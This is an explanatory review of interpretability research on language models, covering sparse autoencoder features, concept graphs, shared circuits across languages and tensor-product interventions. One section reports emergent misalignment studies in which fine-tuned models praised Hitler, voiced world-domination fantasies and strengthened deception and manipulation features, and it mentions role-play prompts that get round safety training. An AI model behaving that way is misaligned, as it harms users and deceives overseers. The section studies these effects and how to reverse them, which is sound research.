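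The autoencoder can also hide composition. Training penalises each additional active feature, which favours a single "red circle" feature over separate features for "red" and "circle". Clarke and colleagues cite a toy experiment in which the original code was purely compositional, but the autoencoder still learned features for whole combinations. This bias makes their discovery of reusable parts more notable. It also means that when a group disappears in a larger autoencoder, this doesn't prove that the model lacks those parts.

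### One concept spread over many features

Like the months, many concepts that vary continuously or form a cycle appear in a model's activity as a curve or surface, which researchers call a manifold. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, asked how autoencoders represent such shapes. They describe three possibilities:

- **Capture:** a few features fire for every value of the concept, and their proportions give the value.
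- **Shattering:** each feature fires for only a small range of values, with almost no overlap.
- **Dilution:** many features fire for overlapping ranges, and some of them are redundant.

Five types of autoencoder trained on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, mostly showed dilution, meaning that each concept needed many more features than its shape had dimensions. For calendar years, most of the autoencoders had some features that fired on years ending in a particular digit and others that carried information about the decade.

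Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, show why training can cause this. Take a circle, and suppose for simplicity that coefficients can be negative. Two perpendicular directions are enough to describe every point on it if both can be active at once. If only one can be active, keeping the error below 10 per cent of the radius takes 16 directions, and keeping it below 1 per cent takes 158. In general, if a concept fills d dimensions and the autoencoder can use only k features for it, with k smaller than d, the number of features needed grows at least as fast as

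(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where t is the size of the activity vector and ε is the largest error allowed.

Some autoencoders add extra features even when they could already use as many as they need, because doing so lowers their training penalty. This penalty is commonly the sum of the sizes of the coefficients. For a point on a circle of radius 1, halfway between two perpendicular feature directions, both coefficients are 0.71, so they add up to 1.41. A third feature pointing straight at the point would need only a coefficient of 1, which lowers the penalty without letting the autoencoder describe anything new. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that this holds for the sum penalty, but not for other ways of keeping the number of active features small.

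They also looked for redundancy in existing autoencoders. They grouped features by direction rather than by co-firing, and counted how many dimensions held 80 per cent of the variation within each group. The median number of features per dimension was 1.67 for the open model Mistral-7B and 2.18 for GPT-2. These ratios overstate the redundancy. Ten perpendicular features have none, but they would score 1.25 because eight dimensions hold 80 per cent of their variation. Groups in the two models are more redundant than that, but typically not by much.

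A map based on such features can make one concept look like several. Seven weekday features may appear as seven nodes even though the model represents the weekdays as a single ring, which the autoencoder has split. If each feature fires for only one weekday, the features may not correlate positively at the level of single tokens. A graph that keeps only positive correlations, as Horta and colleagues' did, would then miss the connection between them.

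### An added adjective can switch features off

If features were reusable parts, adding a part to a phrase should add features and leave the old ones active. A yellow shovel is still a shovel. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with sentences such as "This is a shovel", to which they added up to five adjectives. They compared the features active on the noun before and after, and calculated

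share lost = (features active before but not after) / (features active before)

Typically, 20 to 60 per cent of the features that fired on a noun such as "shovel" stopped firing when an adjective was added, as in "yellow shovel". The losses grew as more adjectives were added, and were often larger in later layers. Trends were similar across models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

Autoencoders don't have to behave this way. Bolik and colleagues also trained some on artificial activity made by adding known, independent directions. In most of these tests, when two directions were active together, the autoencoder used nearly the same features as it had for each one separately. The overlap (Jaccard similarity) was usually between 0.8 and 1 if the autoencoder had enough features.

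Losses are unavoidable in the autoencoders for GPT-2, which always keep the same number of features active, so a new feature has to replace an old one. But features also disappeared in autoencoders without this limit. Another possible cause is absorption, in which a specific feature such as "yellow shovel" activates in place of a general one. The autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models were trained with a method intended to reduce absorption, yet their losses followed the same pattern as those of other types. Bolik and colleagues also doubt that overlap between the features' directions could explain losses this large.

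Many of the lost features had been active earlier in the network. In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma 3 model, about 60 per cent had been, mostly on the noun itself. At the layer where these features disappeared, about 80 per cent of them were close to the firing threshold rather than strongly suppressed. So the model may have computed a property at one layer and no longer needed to represent it as strongly at the next.

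Some of the losses may also be correct. In the original sentence, "shovel" comes straight after "a". A feature that responds to nouns straight after an article should switch off when "yellow" comes between them. The measure counts every feature active on the noun as part of the meaning of "shovel", so it can't separate such cases from a real loss of meaning. The results still show that we can't read the active features as a list of parts that stay the same in every phrase. But the instability may come from the autoencoder, so we can't conclude that the model no longer represents the shovel.

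### Treating the group as the unit

Li and colleagues raise the possibility that these problems arise because single features are too small to interpret, and Bhalla and colleagues argue for studying groups. If the features lost from "yellow shovel" were replaced by others from the same group, counts of active groups would be much more stable than counts of individual features. Bolik and colleagues count individual features, so their results don't show whether this happens.

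Finding the right groups is difficult, because features can fire together either because they represent the same concept or because their concepts appear in the same texts. Bhalla and colleagues try to separate the two with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of active and inactive features a probability proportional to

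exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over all pairs. The value hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires in general, and Jᵢⱼ for how strongly features i and j are linked once all the others have been taken into account. Suppose that "nurse" and "ward" fire together only because both tend to fire with "hospital". Their phi coefficient would be high, but J would be close to zero. If the dictionary has no feature for hospitals, however, the shared topic can still produce a link between them.

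J can also be strongly negative when two features cover different parts of the same concept. Weekday features, for example, would be linked because they almost never fire on the same token. In a test by Bhalla and colleagues with three features each for colours, days and temperatures, J and a measure of conditional co-firing separated the three concepts best, while similarity of direction failed. Li and colleagues' seemingly contradictory results came from comparing thousands of features sorted into a few very broad groups. Features for code may point in roughly the same direction even if we can't use direction to tell which of them belong to the same small concept. Bhalla and colleagues' test also had only nine features, and they regard finding groups afterwards as a workaround until better tools exist.

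Dalili and Mahdavi built groups into the autoencoder from the start. Their GPT-2 version has 4,096 groups of six directions, and each group switches on or off as a whole. In the Mistral version, one group contains the months, arranged in a circle in calendar order. They then tested whether the directions that detect a type of concept, such as weekdays, can also be used to identify the specific member, such as Tuesday. With at most six directions per concept type, the GPT-2 version identified the right member 86.2 per cent of the time, compared with 68.9 per cent for the best ordinary autoencoder. It reconstructed the model's activity slightly less well, and short, automatically generated descriptions were slightly less accurate for predicting when its groups would fire.

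They also tested whether Mistral uses these groups. In sentences where the next word should be a month, the model gave month names a total probability of 86.1 per cent. Removing the part of its activity in the months group lowered that probability to 40.9 per cent, while removing a random part of the same size left it unchanged. The result for weekdays was similar. This is good evidence that the model uses the activity in these groups to name months and days, but it doesn't show that the groups help the model combine concepts.

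Observing co-firing can't provide such evidence, but it can show that a structure exists, most convincingly when the structure also appears without an autoencoder. Bhalla and colleagues, for example, found the weekday ring in plots of Llama's own activity. Co-firing counts are of little use for new combinations. If two concepts never appear together in the sample, their count is zero, and we learn nothing about what the model would do with both. Researchers have to construct the combination and test the model on it, as Bolik and colleagues did with their adjectives, but even "yellow shovel" was probably not new to the models they tested.

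## Concept graphs inside language models and links between domains

Weekdays and months form small groups, but a graph has to cover a whole subject to resemble a map of knowledge. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) built such a graph for biology in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*. They ran an introductory textbook, *Concepts of Biology*, through one of Google's Gemma 2 models and used public autoencoders to find the active features in layers 20 and 21. Each autoencoder has about 65,000 features.

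### A graph of a biology textbook

Many features that fire on a biology textbook respond to punctuation, formatting or phrases common to all textbooks. To remove them, Winnicki and colleagues also ran a history textbook and a geology textbook through the model. They ranked features by how much more they fired on biology than on these contrast books, and by how concentrated their firing was in particular chapters or subchapters. From the top 30,000, they dropped features without a usable description and gave the rest to another language model, along with example sentences and the titles of the chapters where each feature fired. This second model checked whether the concept was visible in the sentences, belonged to biology and was distinctive. Features that passed this check became the nodes of the graph.

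The edges came from counts. A feature was present in a sentence if its strongest activity on any token passed a threshold set for that feature. It was present in a paragraph, subchapter or chapter if it was present in any sentence there. Winnicki and colleagues scored each pair of features by Jaccard similarity, kept each feature's strongest links, and compared the result with the book's own divisions:

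| Counting by | Link weight within one chapter | Distance ratio | Match with chapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 87% | 0.83 | 2.01 |
| Paragraph | 81% | 0.78 | 2.19 |
| Subchapter | 58% | 0.85 | 1.11 |
| Chapter | 23% | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The first measure is the share of link weight that joins features with the same main chapter. If the features were spread evenly over 20 chapters, random links would put about 5 per cent of the weight within chapters, so 87 per cent is high. The distance ratio shows a weaker effect. At the sentence level, two features from the same chapter were on average only 17 per cent closer in the graph than two from different chapters. The last column is a score based on mutual information, which has no fixed maximum and is mainly useful for comparing the rows. Counting by whole chapters works worst, presumably because a feature that fires once in a chapter then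 counts as much as one that fires on every page.

Winnicki and colleagues acknowledge that chapter information entered the filtering, though they didn't use the chapter labels to arrange the graph. A filter that selects for features confined to a few chapters produces some of the result by itself. Suppose two features each appear in 100 sentences, 90 of them in the feature's main chapter. If their main chapters differ, they can share at most 20 sentences, so their Jaccard similarity can't exceed 20/180, or about 0.11, whereas it can be as high as 1 if they have the same main chapter.

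A graph built from the book's vocabulary alone would probably look similar. The match with the chapters therefore shows that the chosen features follow the book's topics, but it is weak evidence about how Gemma organises biology.

Winnicki and colleagues hoped that the graph would reveal concepts that connect neighbouring parts of the subject. One of their examples is a link between features for "yellow" and "national parks", which comes from Yellowstone. The link reflects a real pattern in the text, but it doesn't help with reasoning about colours or parks. A Jaccard score can't distinguish it from a more useful link, such as the one between breathing and circulation through oxygen.

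A stricter method removes some misleading links. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* describes graphs that account for the other features when linking two, as Bhalla and colleagues' Ising model does. It also uses resampled data as a baseline for what would appear by chance. The resulting graphs for Gemma features are sparse and stable, and many of their small neighbourhoods make sense. But the method could still link "yellow" to "national parks", because the two go together in the name Yellowstone.

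### "Appears with" and "contributes to"

Winnicki and colleagues built a second graph to show how features in one layer lead to features in the next. For this they used a transcoder. Unlike an autoencoder, which reproduces its input, a transcoder takes the activity at one point in a network and predicts what the network's next computation will add to it. Like an autoencoder, it does this with a large set of internal units, called latents, of which only a few are active at once:

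t = ReLU(Rx), Δx = Wt

Here x is the activity in layer 20, t lists the activity of the latents, and Δx is the predicted change from layer 20 to layer 21. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each latent has a row in R, which is the pattern that activates it, and a column in W, which is the pattern it adds. The transcoder in this study had about 16,000 latents.

To score an edge from feature a in layer 20 to feature b in layer 21, Winnicki and colleagues multiplied three numbers for each latent:

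- how well a's direction matches the pattern that activates the latent
- how active the latent is
- how well the pattern that the latent adds matches the pattern that activates b

If these are 0.5, 2 and 0.4, the latent contributes their product, 0.4, to the edge. They counted this product only for tokens on which a and b were both active, and treated negative matches as zero. They then summed the results over all latents and tokens in a sentence.

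An edge in the co-occurrence graph means "appears with", and we can check it by counting more text. An edge in the transcoder graph is supposed to mean "contributes to", which is a claim about computation that the score doesn't establish. The score counts feature a's match with a latent in full, even if feature a is barely active and other features contributed most of the latent's activation. Feature b might also have been active without the latent, because much of the activity in layer 20 passes into layer 21 unchanged. Winnicki and colleagues say that the edges aren't literal causal claims, and they describe better edge weights as the most important improvement to make. Silencing feature a and checking whether feature b becomes less active would test the claim directly.

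Finally, a second language model labelled the edges. It received sentences in which both features fired and sentences in which only one did, and proposed a short phrase for the relation. For transcoder edges it also received a description of the main latent as a hint. The labels give the graph the relation types that co-activation lacks, but the second model infers them from the sentences. It might write "pumps" between "heart" and "blood", although the number on Gemma's edge would be the same if the heart merely contained blood. Fodor and Pylyshyn's point about the names on nodes also applies to these labels.

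Co-activation can still help researchers find the parts a model uses, provided they then test those parts by intervening on them. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues used a handful of prompts to find groups of co-active features for concepts such as countries and relations such as "capital city". Removing a group changed the model's answers in predictable ways. Boosting the group for a different country or relation made the model answer as if the question had been about that country or relation, and boosting a country group and a relation group together produced answers that reflected both changes.

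### One circuit in three languages

If a model uses the same feature in two domains, the feature links them even when their texts have little in common. Languages are a good place to look for such links. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a transcoder with 30 million features across all the layers, then traced which features led to the model's output for a given prompt. They estimate that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they describe are successes.

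In one case, Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness, while separate features represented the language and helped to select the right word. Of the 27 features in the parts of the circuit that seemed independent of language, 20 were active for all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after the researchers removed minor features.

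Overlap of this kind is still only co-activation, so they swapped parts of the circuit and recorded the answers:

| Part replaced | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | Synonyms | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| "Small" | "Hot" | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language of the prompt | Another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

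The synonym and "hot" features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. Each swap changed only one component of the answer, which is strong evidence that the model shares these parts between languages. In the synonym swap, however, the new features had to be about four times as active as usual before the answer changed, and Lindsey and colleagues used six times. The features they replaced may therefore be only part of what the model uses to produce opposites. Claude had also surely seen synonyms and opposites in all three languages during training, so the experiment shows that the model reuses these parts, but not that it can combine them in new ways.

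Lindsey and colleagues measured how common such sharing is, using paragraphs on many topics and their translations. For each pair of languages, they calculated the Jaccard similarity between the features active in the two versions and compared it with the similarity for unrelated paragraphs. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while features in the first and last layers were much more specific to one language. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and the two European languages.

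Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, found a similar pattern in open models without using an autoencoder or a transcoder. They compared the models' activity for 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations. Activity was more alike for translations than for mismatched sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. They also used the logit lens, which applies a model's final step, scoring possible next tokens, to an earlier layer. When Llama-3 processed Chinese text, its activity from layer 17 to layer 31 was closer to the English word for what came next than to the Chinese word. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, the activity for English text passed through a stage where it was closer to Chinese.

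The shared code doesn't depend on a model having a main language to translate everything into. BLOOM, whose training data was more evenly divided among languages, also had similar activity for translations, though its middle layers didn't resemble any one language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports a more controlled test, in which models trained on different proportions of English formed shared circuits even when no language dominated. In Claude, English is more like a default, in that the shared features for largeness often have stronger direct links to the English words than to words in other languages.

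The word-vector theory is one possible explanation for how these links form, because a word and its translation usually have similar relations to other words. But that theory was tested on English text, and a model trained on several languages may also learn from translations in its data.

Circuits can be similar without being shared. *The Same but Different* reports that English and Chinese models, including models trained on only one of the languages, use the same circuit for the same grammatical process. Separate networks can't share a feature, so the task alone may lead them to the same solution. Within one model, researchers can use a swap to test whether both languages depend on the same part.

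Sharing between languages is also incomplete. Sun, Huang and colleagues report in *Bridging the Language Gap* that models can answer a question in English that requires combining several facts, but fail on the same question in another language. The model may lack one of the facts in the other language, or it may store the fact but be unable to retrieve it when asked in that language.

### Addition in a bibliography

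In the same study of Claude, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that links domains that seem less alike than two languages. When Claude adds 36 and 59, this feature responds to the sum of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and helps produce an answer ending in 5. It also fires in astronomical tables, spreadsheets and academic references.

One of these references cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. The reference contains no explicit addition problem, but Claude predicts the year using features for the journal's founding date and several of its ordinary addition features. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

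The model can also use the result of a sum as a step in a longer calculation. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering "9", but features that respond to the form of the expression help direct the 9 into the multiplication, and the model answers 27. This explanation rests on the traced graph and is less certain than the result for the journal, but it suggests how a shared part could be used for different tasks without being relearned for each one.

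### Words, code and pictures

Wu and colleagues looked for the same kind of sharing between English and other types of data by adding the activity for English words to the model's activity. In one test, they subtracted the activity for "Bad" from the activity for "Good" and added the difference while Llama-3 continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. This changed the sentiment of the text about as well as using Spanish or Chinese words did, and it had little effect on relevance. The result shows that the languages share a direction for sentiment. But making a whole passage more cheerful doesn't show that the model can combine that direction with anything else.

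In a more precise test, Wu and colleagues gave Llama the sum "4=1+", which it would normally complete with "3". When they shifted the activity from the English word "three" towards "two", the model wrote "2" and then added "+1", which made the sum correct. With the best settings, this worked for more than 90 per cent of 846 sums. They take the correction as evidence that the change affected the model's reasoning, but the model might have added "+1" only in response to the "2" it had just written. It is safer to conclude that the model represents English number words and written digits in partly the same way.

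Their test with computer code gives better evidence about roles. In Python, range(5) counts up from 0 and stops before 5, while range(0, 5) does the same but states the starting point. Wu and colleagues took 159 places where a program used the short form and added the difference between the words "start" and "end" to Llama-2's activity. In up to 67 per cent of cases, the model switched to the long form. It wrote "0" rather than the word "start", so the added direction must have worked as a role that the model filled with a suitable value.

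Wu and colleagues also checked whether the shared code records who did what. They used sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", each paired with a logical formula that names the seller, the recipient and the thing sold. Llama's activity for a sentence was closer to its activity for the right formula than to its activity for a formula with the two names swapped. Adding up vectors for the words couldn't produce this result, because both formulas contain the same words. BLOOM did little better than chance. The researchers didn't intervene on the activity in this test, so it shows that the activity contains information about roles but not that the model uses it.

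The image experiments used models that divide an image into patches and process the patches alongside text. The models' activity for 1,000 photographs was closer to their activity for the matching captions than for other captions, although nobody had trained the models specifically to make the two similar. In plain red, green, blue or black images, the word closest to a patch's activity in the middle layers was the name of its colour up to about 20 per cent of the time. That is far above chance in a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, but most patches were still closest to some other word.

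To test whether the link affects the model's output, Wu and colleagues gave the model Chameleon images with two colours. They replaced the activity for one colour's patches with the vector for another colour's name, then asked which two colours the image contained. They used two colours because inserting the vector for "green" might simply make the model more likely to write "green". That bias should affect both parts of the answer, whereas a real change to the model's representation of the image should replace one colour and leave the other. Wu and colleagues report that interventions of this kind reliably changed the output as intended, though the image test had only 48 cases and used only blocks of colour.

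### Narrow training with broad effects

Links between domains can also have unwelcome effects. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write code with security flaws sometimes behaved badly on unrelated topics, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Some responses named Hitler as an ideal dinner guest or described fantasies of dominating the world. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial material raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent.

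Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the link inside a model in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used an autoencoder to compare the model's activity before and after fine-tuning, and found several features associated with misaligned characters, which they called persona features. They named the most important one, number 10 in their list, the "toxic persona" feature. In the training text, it fired most strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters. It also fired on prompts designed to get round a model's safety training by giving it a new character to play.

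In the main test, Wang and colleagues artificially activated the feature in the original model, which had not learned any bad code. This feature pushed the model towards misalignment more strongly than any other they tested. They also found that the feature could predict whether a fine-tuned model would misbehave, and that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behaviour.

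*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to four open models. Fine-tuning on harmful examples strengthened features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and characters used to evade safety training, and weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Boosting a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. Steering single features in misaligned models brought their rate of misaligned answers back almost to its original level. This second result suggests that much of the effect of fine-tuning passes through features that researchers can identify.

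Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for the source of these features. They repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and characters who cause harm. If the same characters lie, threaten and give dangerous advice, a model could use one feature to predict all of these behaviours. Training it on just one of them would then strengthen the shared feature and make the model show the others too, which may explain the link.

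*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues) offers a second explanation that doesn't involve a villain. A model's features have overlapping directions, so strengthening one also strengthens its neighbours. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding 10 units along one adds 3 units along the other. Strengthening a harmless-looking feature could therefore activate a harmful one just because their directions are close. Both explanations may be right, since features that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar directions.

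*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that fits either one. Fine-tuning shifted a model's activity in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions, with moderate to high overlap. But it worsened some answers more than others, and the model's activity on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards.

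Reversing an effect doesn't prove that we have found its cause. The researchers who fine-tuned Llama on financial material took a direction for honesty from the original model and added it to the misaligned one, using two methods:

| Model | Misaligned answers | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 56.3% |
| After fine-tuning | 40.7% | 46.2% |
| With honesty added, first method | 24.2% | 79.4% |
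| With honesty added, second method | 20.8% | 74.6% |

The model became more honest than it was originally, but at least a fifth of its answers were still misaligned. Adding honesty therefore counteracts part of the misalignment, but a loss of honesty can't fully explain it. Persona features are better candidates for the cause because fine-tuning strengthens them and steering them can undo nearly all of the misalignment.

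Even if a persona feature does carry the effect, it doesn't link domains the way Claude's addition feature does. Changing "6 plus 9" to "9 plus 9" gave the right new answer for the journal, because Claude combined the feature with the other information in the reference. Swapping opposites for synonyms likewise gave the right word in each language. Strengthening the toxic persona, however, makes answers worse on many topics, whether or not the question calls for such a persona. Interventions can confirm that both kinds of link are causal, so to identify a reusable part, researchers must also check that the changed answer is correct for each domain. The persona feature might pass that test in fiction, where a villain should sound like one on any subject. But a request for computer code doesn't call for a villain, so there the link only spreads the effect of the training.

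## Interventions: does the network compute with the parts?

A "Texas" feature may fire every time a language model correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model might use this feature to find the answer, or the feature might be a by-product of reading "Dallas". Both explanations predict the same activity on every ordinary prompt. But if we change the feature and keep the prompt the same, the answer should change only if the model uses the feature.

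Interventions can still mislead. An edit can put the network in a state that no real input produces. For example, if a model stores the weekdays in a ring, replacing one day's activity with the average for all seven moves it to the centre of the ring, which represents no day. The later layers were never trained on such activity, so a wrong answer may only show that they handle it badly. Interventions can also miss a part that the model does use, if the model has a backup route. Suppose a model can reach "Austin" either through Texas or directly from Dallas, and either route is enough. Silencing the Texas feature then doesn't change the answer, and we would wrongly conclude that the model never uses it.

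Replacing a part with another of the same kind reduces both problems. If replacing the part for Tuesday with the part for Friday makes the model give the right answer for Friday, damage is an unlikely explanation, and any backup route evidently did not restore the original answer.

### A code for who does what

To move "cats" from subject to object inside a model, researchers need to know what "cats as subject" looks like there. McCoy and colleagues work this out with the tensor product representation, Smolensky's solution to the binding problem. In their version, the code for a sentence is

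W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ is the vector for a filler, such as "cats", and rᵢ is the vector for its role, such as subject. The tensor product ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other and arranges the results in a grid. Adding up the grids gives a code for the whole sentence. The matrix W then stretches, rotates and mixes these numbers into a vector of the length that the network uses, and b is a constant vector added at the end.

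Let "cats" be (1, 2), "dogs" (3, 1), the subject role (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). We can leave out "chase", which contributes the same grid to both sentences. In this table, each pair of brackets is one row of a grid:

| Sentence | Subject's grid | Object's grid | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (1, 1), (2, 2) | (3, −3), (1, −1) | (4, −2), (3, 1) |
| Dogs chase cats | (3, 3), (1, 1) | (1, −1), (2, −2) | (4, 2), (3, −1) |

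The two sums have the same left-hand column, (4, 3), which is "cats" plus "dogs" and is the same whichever animal does the chasing. They differ in the right-hand column, which is the subject's vector minus the object's, so its sign flips when the animals swap roles.

We can also recover the subject from the sum by multiplying each row by the subject role, number by number, adding the products and halving the result. For "cats chase dogs", this gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for "cats". For "dogs chase cats", it gives (3, 1), the vector for "dogs". A linear calculation of this kind recovers every filler exactly if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

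The scheme also distinguishes Fodor and Pylyshyn's "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" from "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" by using six roles, three for each clause. It needs one vector per word and one per role, rather than a separate feature for every combination.

### Fitting the code and putting it in place

McCoy and colleagues used a procedure called DISCOVER to test whether ordinary training produces such codes. In one example, a small network reads a list of letters, compresses it into a single vector, and uses that vector to write the list backwards. The letters are the fillers, but the researchers have to guess the roles. A letter's role might be its position from the left, its position from the right, both positions, or the letters on either side of it.

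For each guess, DISCOVER adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's own vectors. The researchers then replace the network's vector for a new list with the formula's vector and run the rest of the network to produce an answer.

They did this with ten copies of the list-reversing network. When each role combined a letter's position counted from the left with its position counted from the right, every copy got at least 99.98 per cent of the lists right. Counting only from the right worked nearly as well, but counting only from the left worked badly. This makes sense for a network that has to start with the last letter. A formula that gave all the letters the same role, and so recorded which letters were present but not their order, also failed.

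McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four network designs, including transformers, and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its start and end. When the formula included positions from both ends, average accuracy was above 99 per cent in 11 of the 12 combinations and 97.3 per cent in the other. They also trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order doesn't matter. The formula without positions worked reasonably well for these networks, so they seem to rely on a code for order mainly when their task requires one.

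### Seven language models

A language model produces a vector for every token, so no single vector obviously represents a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the vector at the final full stop summarizes the sentence, because the model has seen every word by then. They tested seven open models, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. For each model, they trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from the full stop's vector, then gave that network the formula's vector instead.

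For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the reader was right every time with either vector. For sentences with more varied grammar, it often did better with the formula's vector than with the language model's own. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy was 96 per cent with the formula's vector and 71 per cent with the model's. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model follows the code imperfectly and that the formula removes the noise. But the researchers give the formula the correct words and positions, so it can restore information that the model's vector has partly lost. A successful replacement therefore doesn't show that the model's vector contains everything in the formula.

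In this experiment, roles based on word order worked better than roles based on grammar, even when the task was to produce a grammatical analysis. Because the reader was a new network, the experiment couldn't show whether the language models themselves use the code.

### Replacing a whole prompt

For that, McCoy and colleagues turned to GPT-OSS-20b's own answers in four domains:

- **Arithmetic:** sums such as 7 + −6 × 3.
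- **Logic:** choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises.
- **Computer code:** predicting what a short Python function does to a list of letters.
- **Language:** making a sentence passive, changing it from past to present, or turning it into a question.

The intervention replaced the model's vectors for every token in the problem, in all 25 layers, with vectors built from the formula. It left only the fixed instructions and worked examples unchanged. Each token's new vector encoded that token and all the earlier ones. A role specified both the earlier word's place in the sentence and the place of the token whose vector recorded it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "poet" includes "spy" in the role "subject noun, recorded at the object noun".

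With these roles, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on all six tasks. GPT-OSS normally scored 76 per cent on the logic task and at least 94 per cent on the others. Formulas in which each token represented only itself did worse, so the model's vectors must combine information about several words.

### Moving "clever" to another noun

Replacing everything at once shows that the formula contains what the model needs, but not that the model treats the parts separately. Since the code is a sum, researchers can change one part by subtracting it and adding another. Suppose that GPT-OSS reads "The clever doctor helped the lawyer". The edit is

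new vector = old vector − W(clever ⊗ subject adjective) + W(clever ⊗ object adjective)

and the model should then respond as if it had read "The doctor helped the clever lawyer". Later tokens also carry a record of "clever", so McCoy and colleagues make a matching edit to each of them in every layer.

They tried 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each, and on average the model gave the intended new answer 90.3 per cent of the time. These are some of the results:

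| Edit | Intended answer |
|---|---|
| Change a number in a sum | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in a sum | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective to the other noun | 98.0% |
| Move a phrase such as "near the gardener" | 89.2% |
| Move a clause such as "who helped the nurse" | 95.8% |

The three language edits in the table come from the task of changing past tense to present and moved words from the object to the subject. Most of these results are above the overall average, so some of the other edits must have worked less well.

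Moving a clause gives especially good evidence because the model must compute the verb form from the new arrangement. If "who helped the nurse" moves from "the lawyers" to "the doctor", the present-tense verb has to change from "help" to "helps". General damage or a push towards a particular word wouldn't produce a correct sentence with the right verb ending.

McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the word's own vectors. This was nearly enough to replace one word with another, but much less effective for moving a word to a new role. The model therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly in those vectors and to spread information about structure over many tokens.

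A sceptic might say that these edits only change a word's place in the word order. To check, the researchers paired edits that are identical in word order but different in grammar. In both of these sentences, "popular" moves from fifth to eighth place:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

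For this pair, each edit worked on its own sentence every time and never on the other. If the edits relied only on word order, each would have worked on both. The separation was weaker for some sentences with "who" clauses. In the worst case, the edits made for a sentence worked at least 98 per cent of the time, but those made for the other sentence still worked 39 and 61 per cent of the time. So the edits depend mainly on grammar, but also somewhat on word order.

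### Could a flexible formula fit anything?

A formula with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce a network's vectors even if the network builds them in a quite different way. In DISCOVER's formula for GPT-OSS, the filler vectors have 100 numbers, the role vectors 50 and the model's own vectors 2,880, so W alone contains 14.4 million adjustable numbers (100 × 50 × 2,880) in each layer.

Size doesn't guarantee success, however. In copying, reversing and alternating letters, the three tasks that depend on order, roles based on neighbouring letters always did worse than positions from both ends, although there were 729 roles of the first type and only 21 of the second. Any version of the formula must also add up the contributions of its parts. With positions counted from the left, for example, the codes for four lists must satisfy

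QMZ − QS + VS = VMZ

This is the same kind of parallelogram as king − man + woman = queen, and a network has no obligation to obey it.

But a sum of parts isn't necessarily a reusable code. The letter networks have 26 letters and 21 positions, which make 546 pairs, and the grid in the formula has 20 × 20 = 400 numbers, nearly enough to give each pair its own unrelated code. We then couldn't infer anything about the code for "C in third place" from the code for "C in first place", just as we couldn't with unrelated features for "cats as subject" and "cats as object". Edits would still work, because the researchers could subtract one pair's code and add another's.

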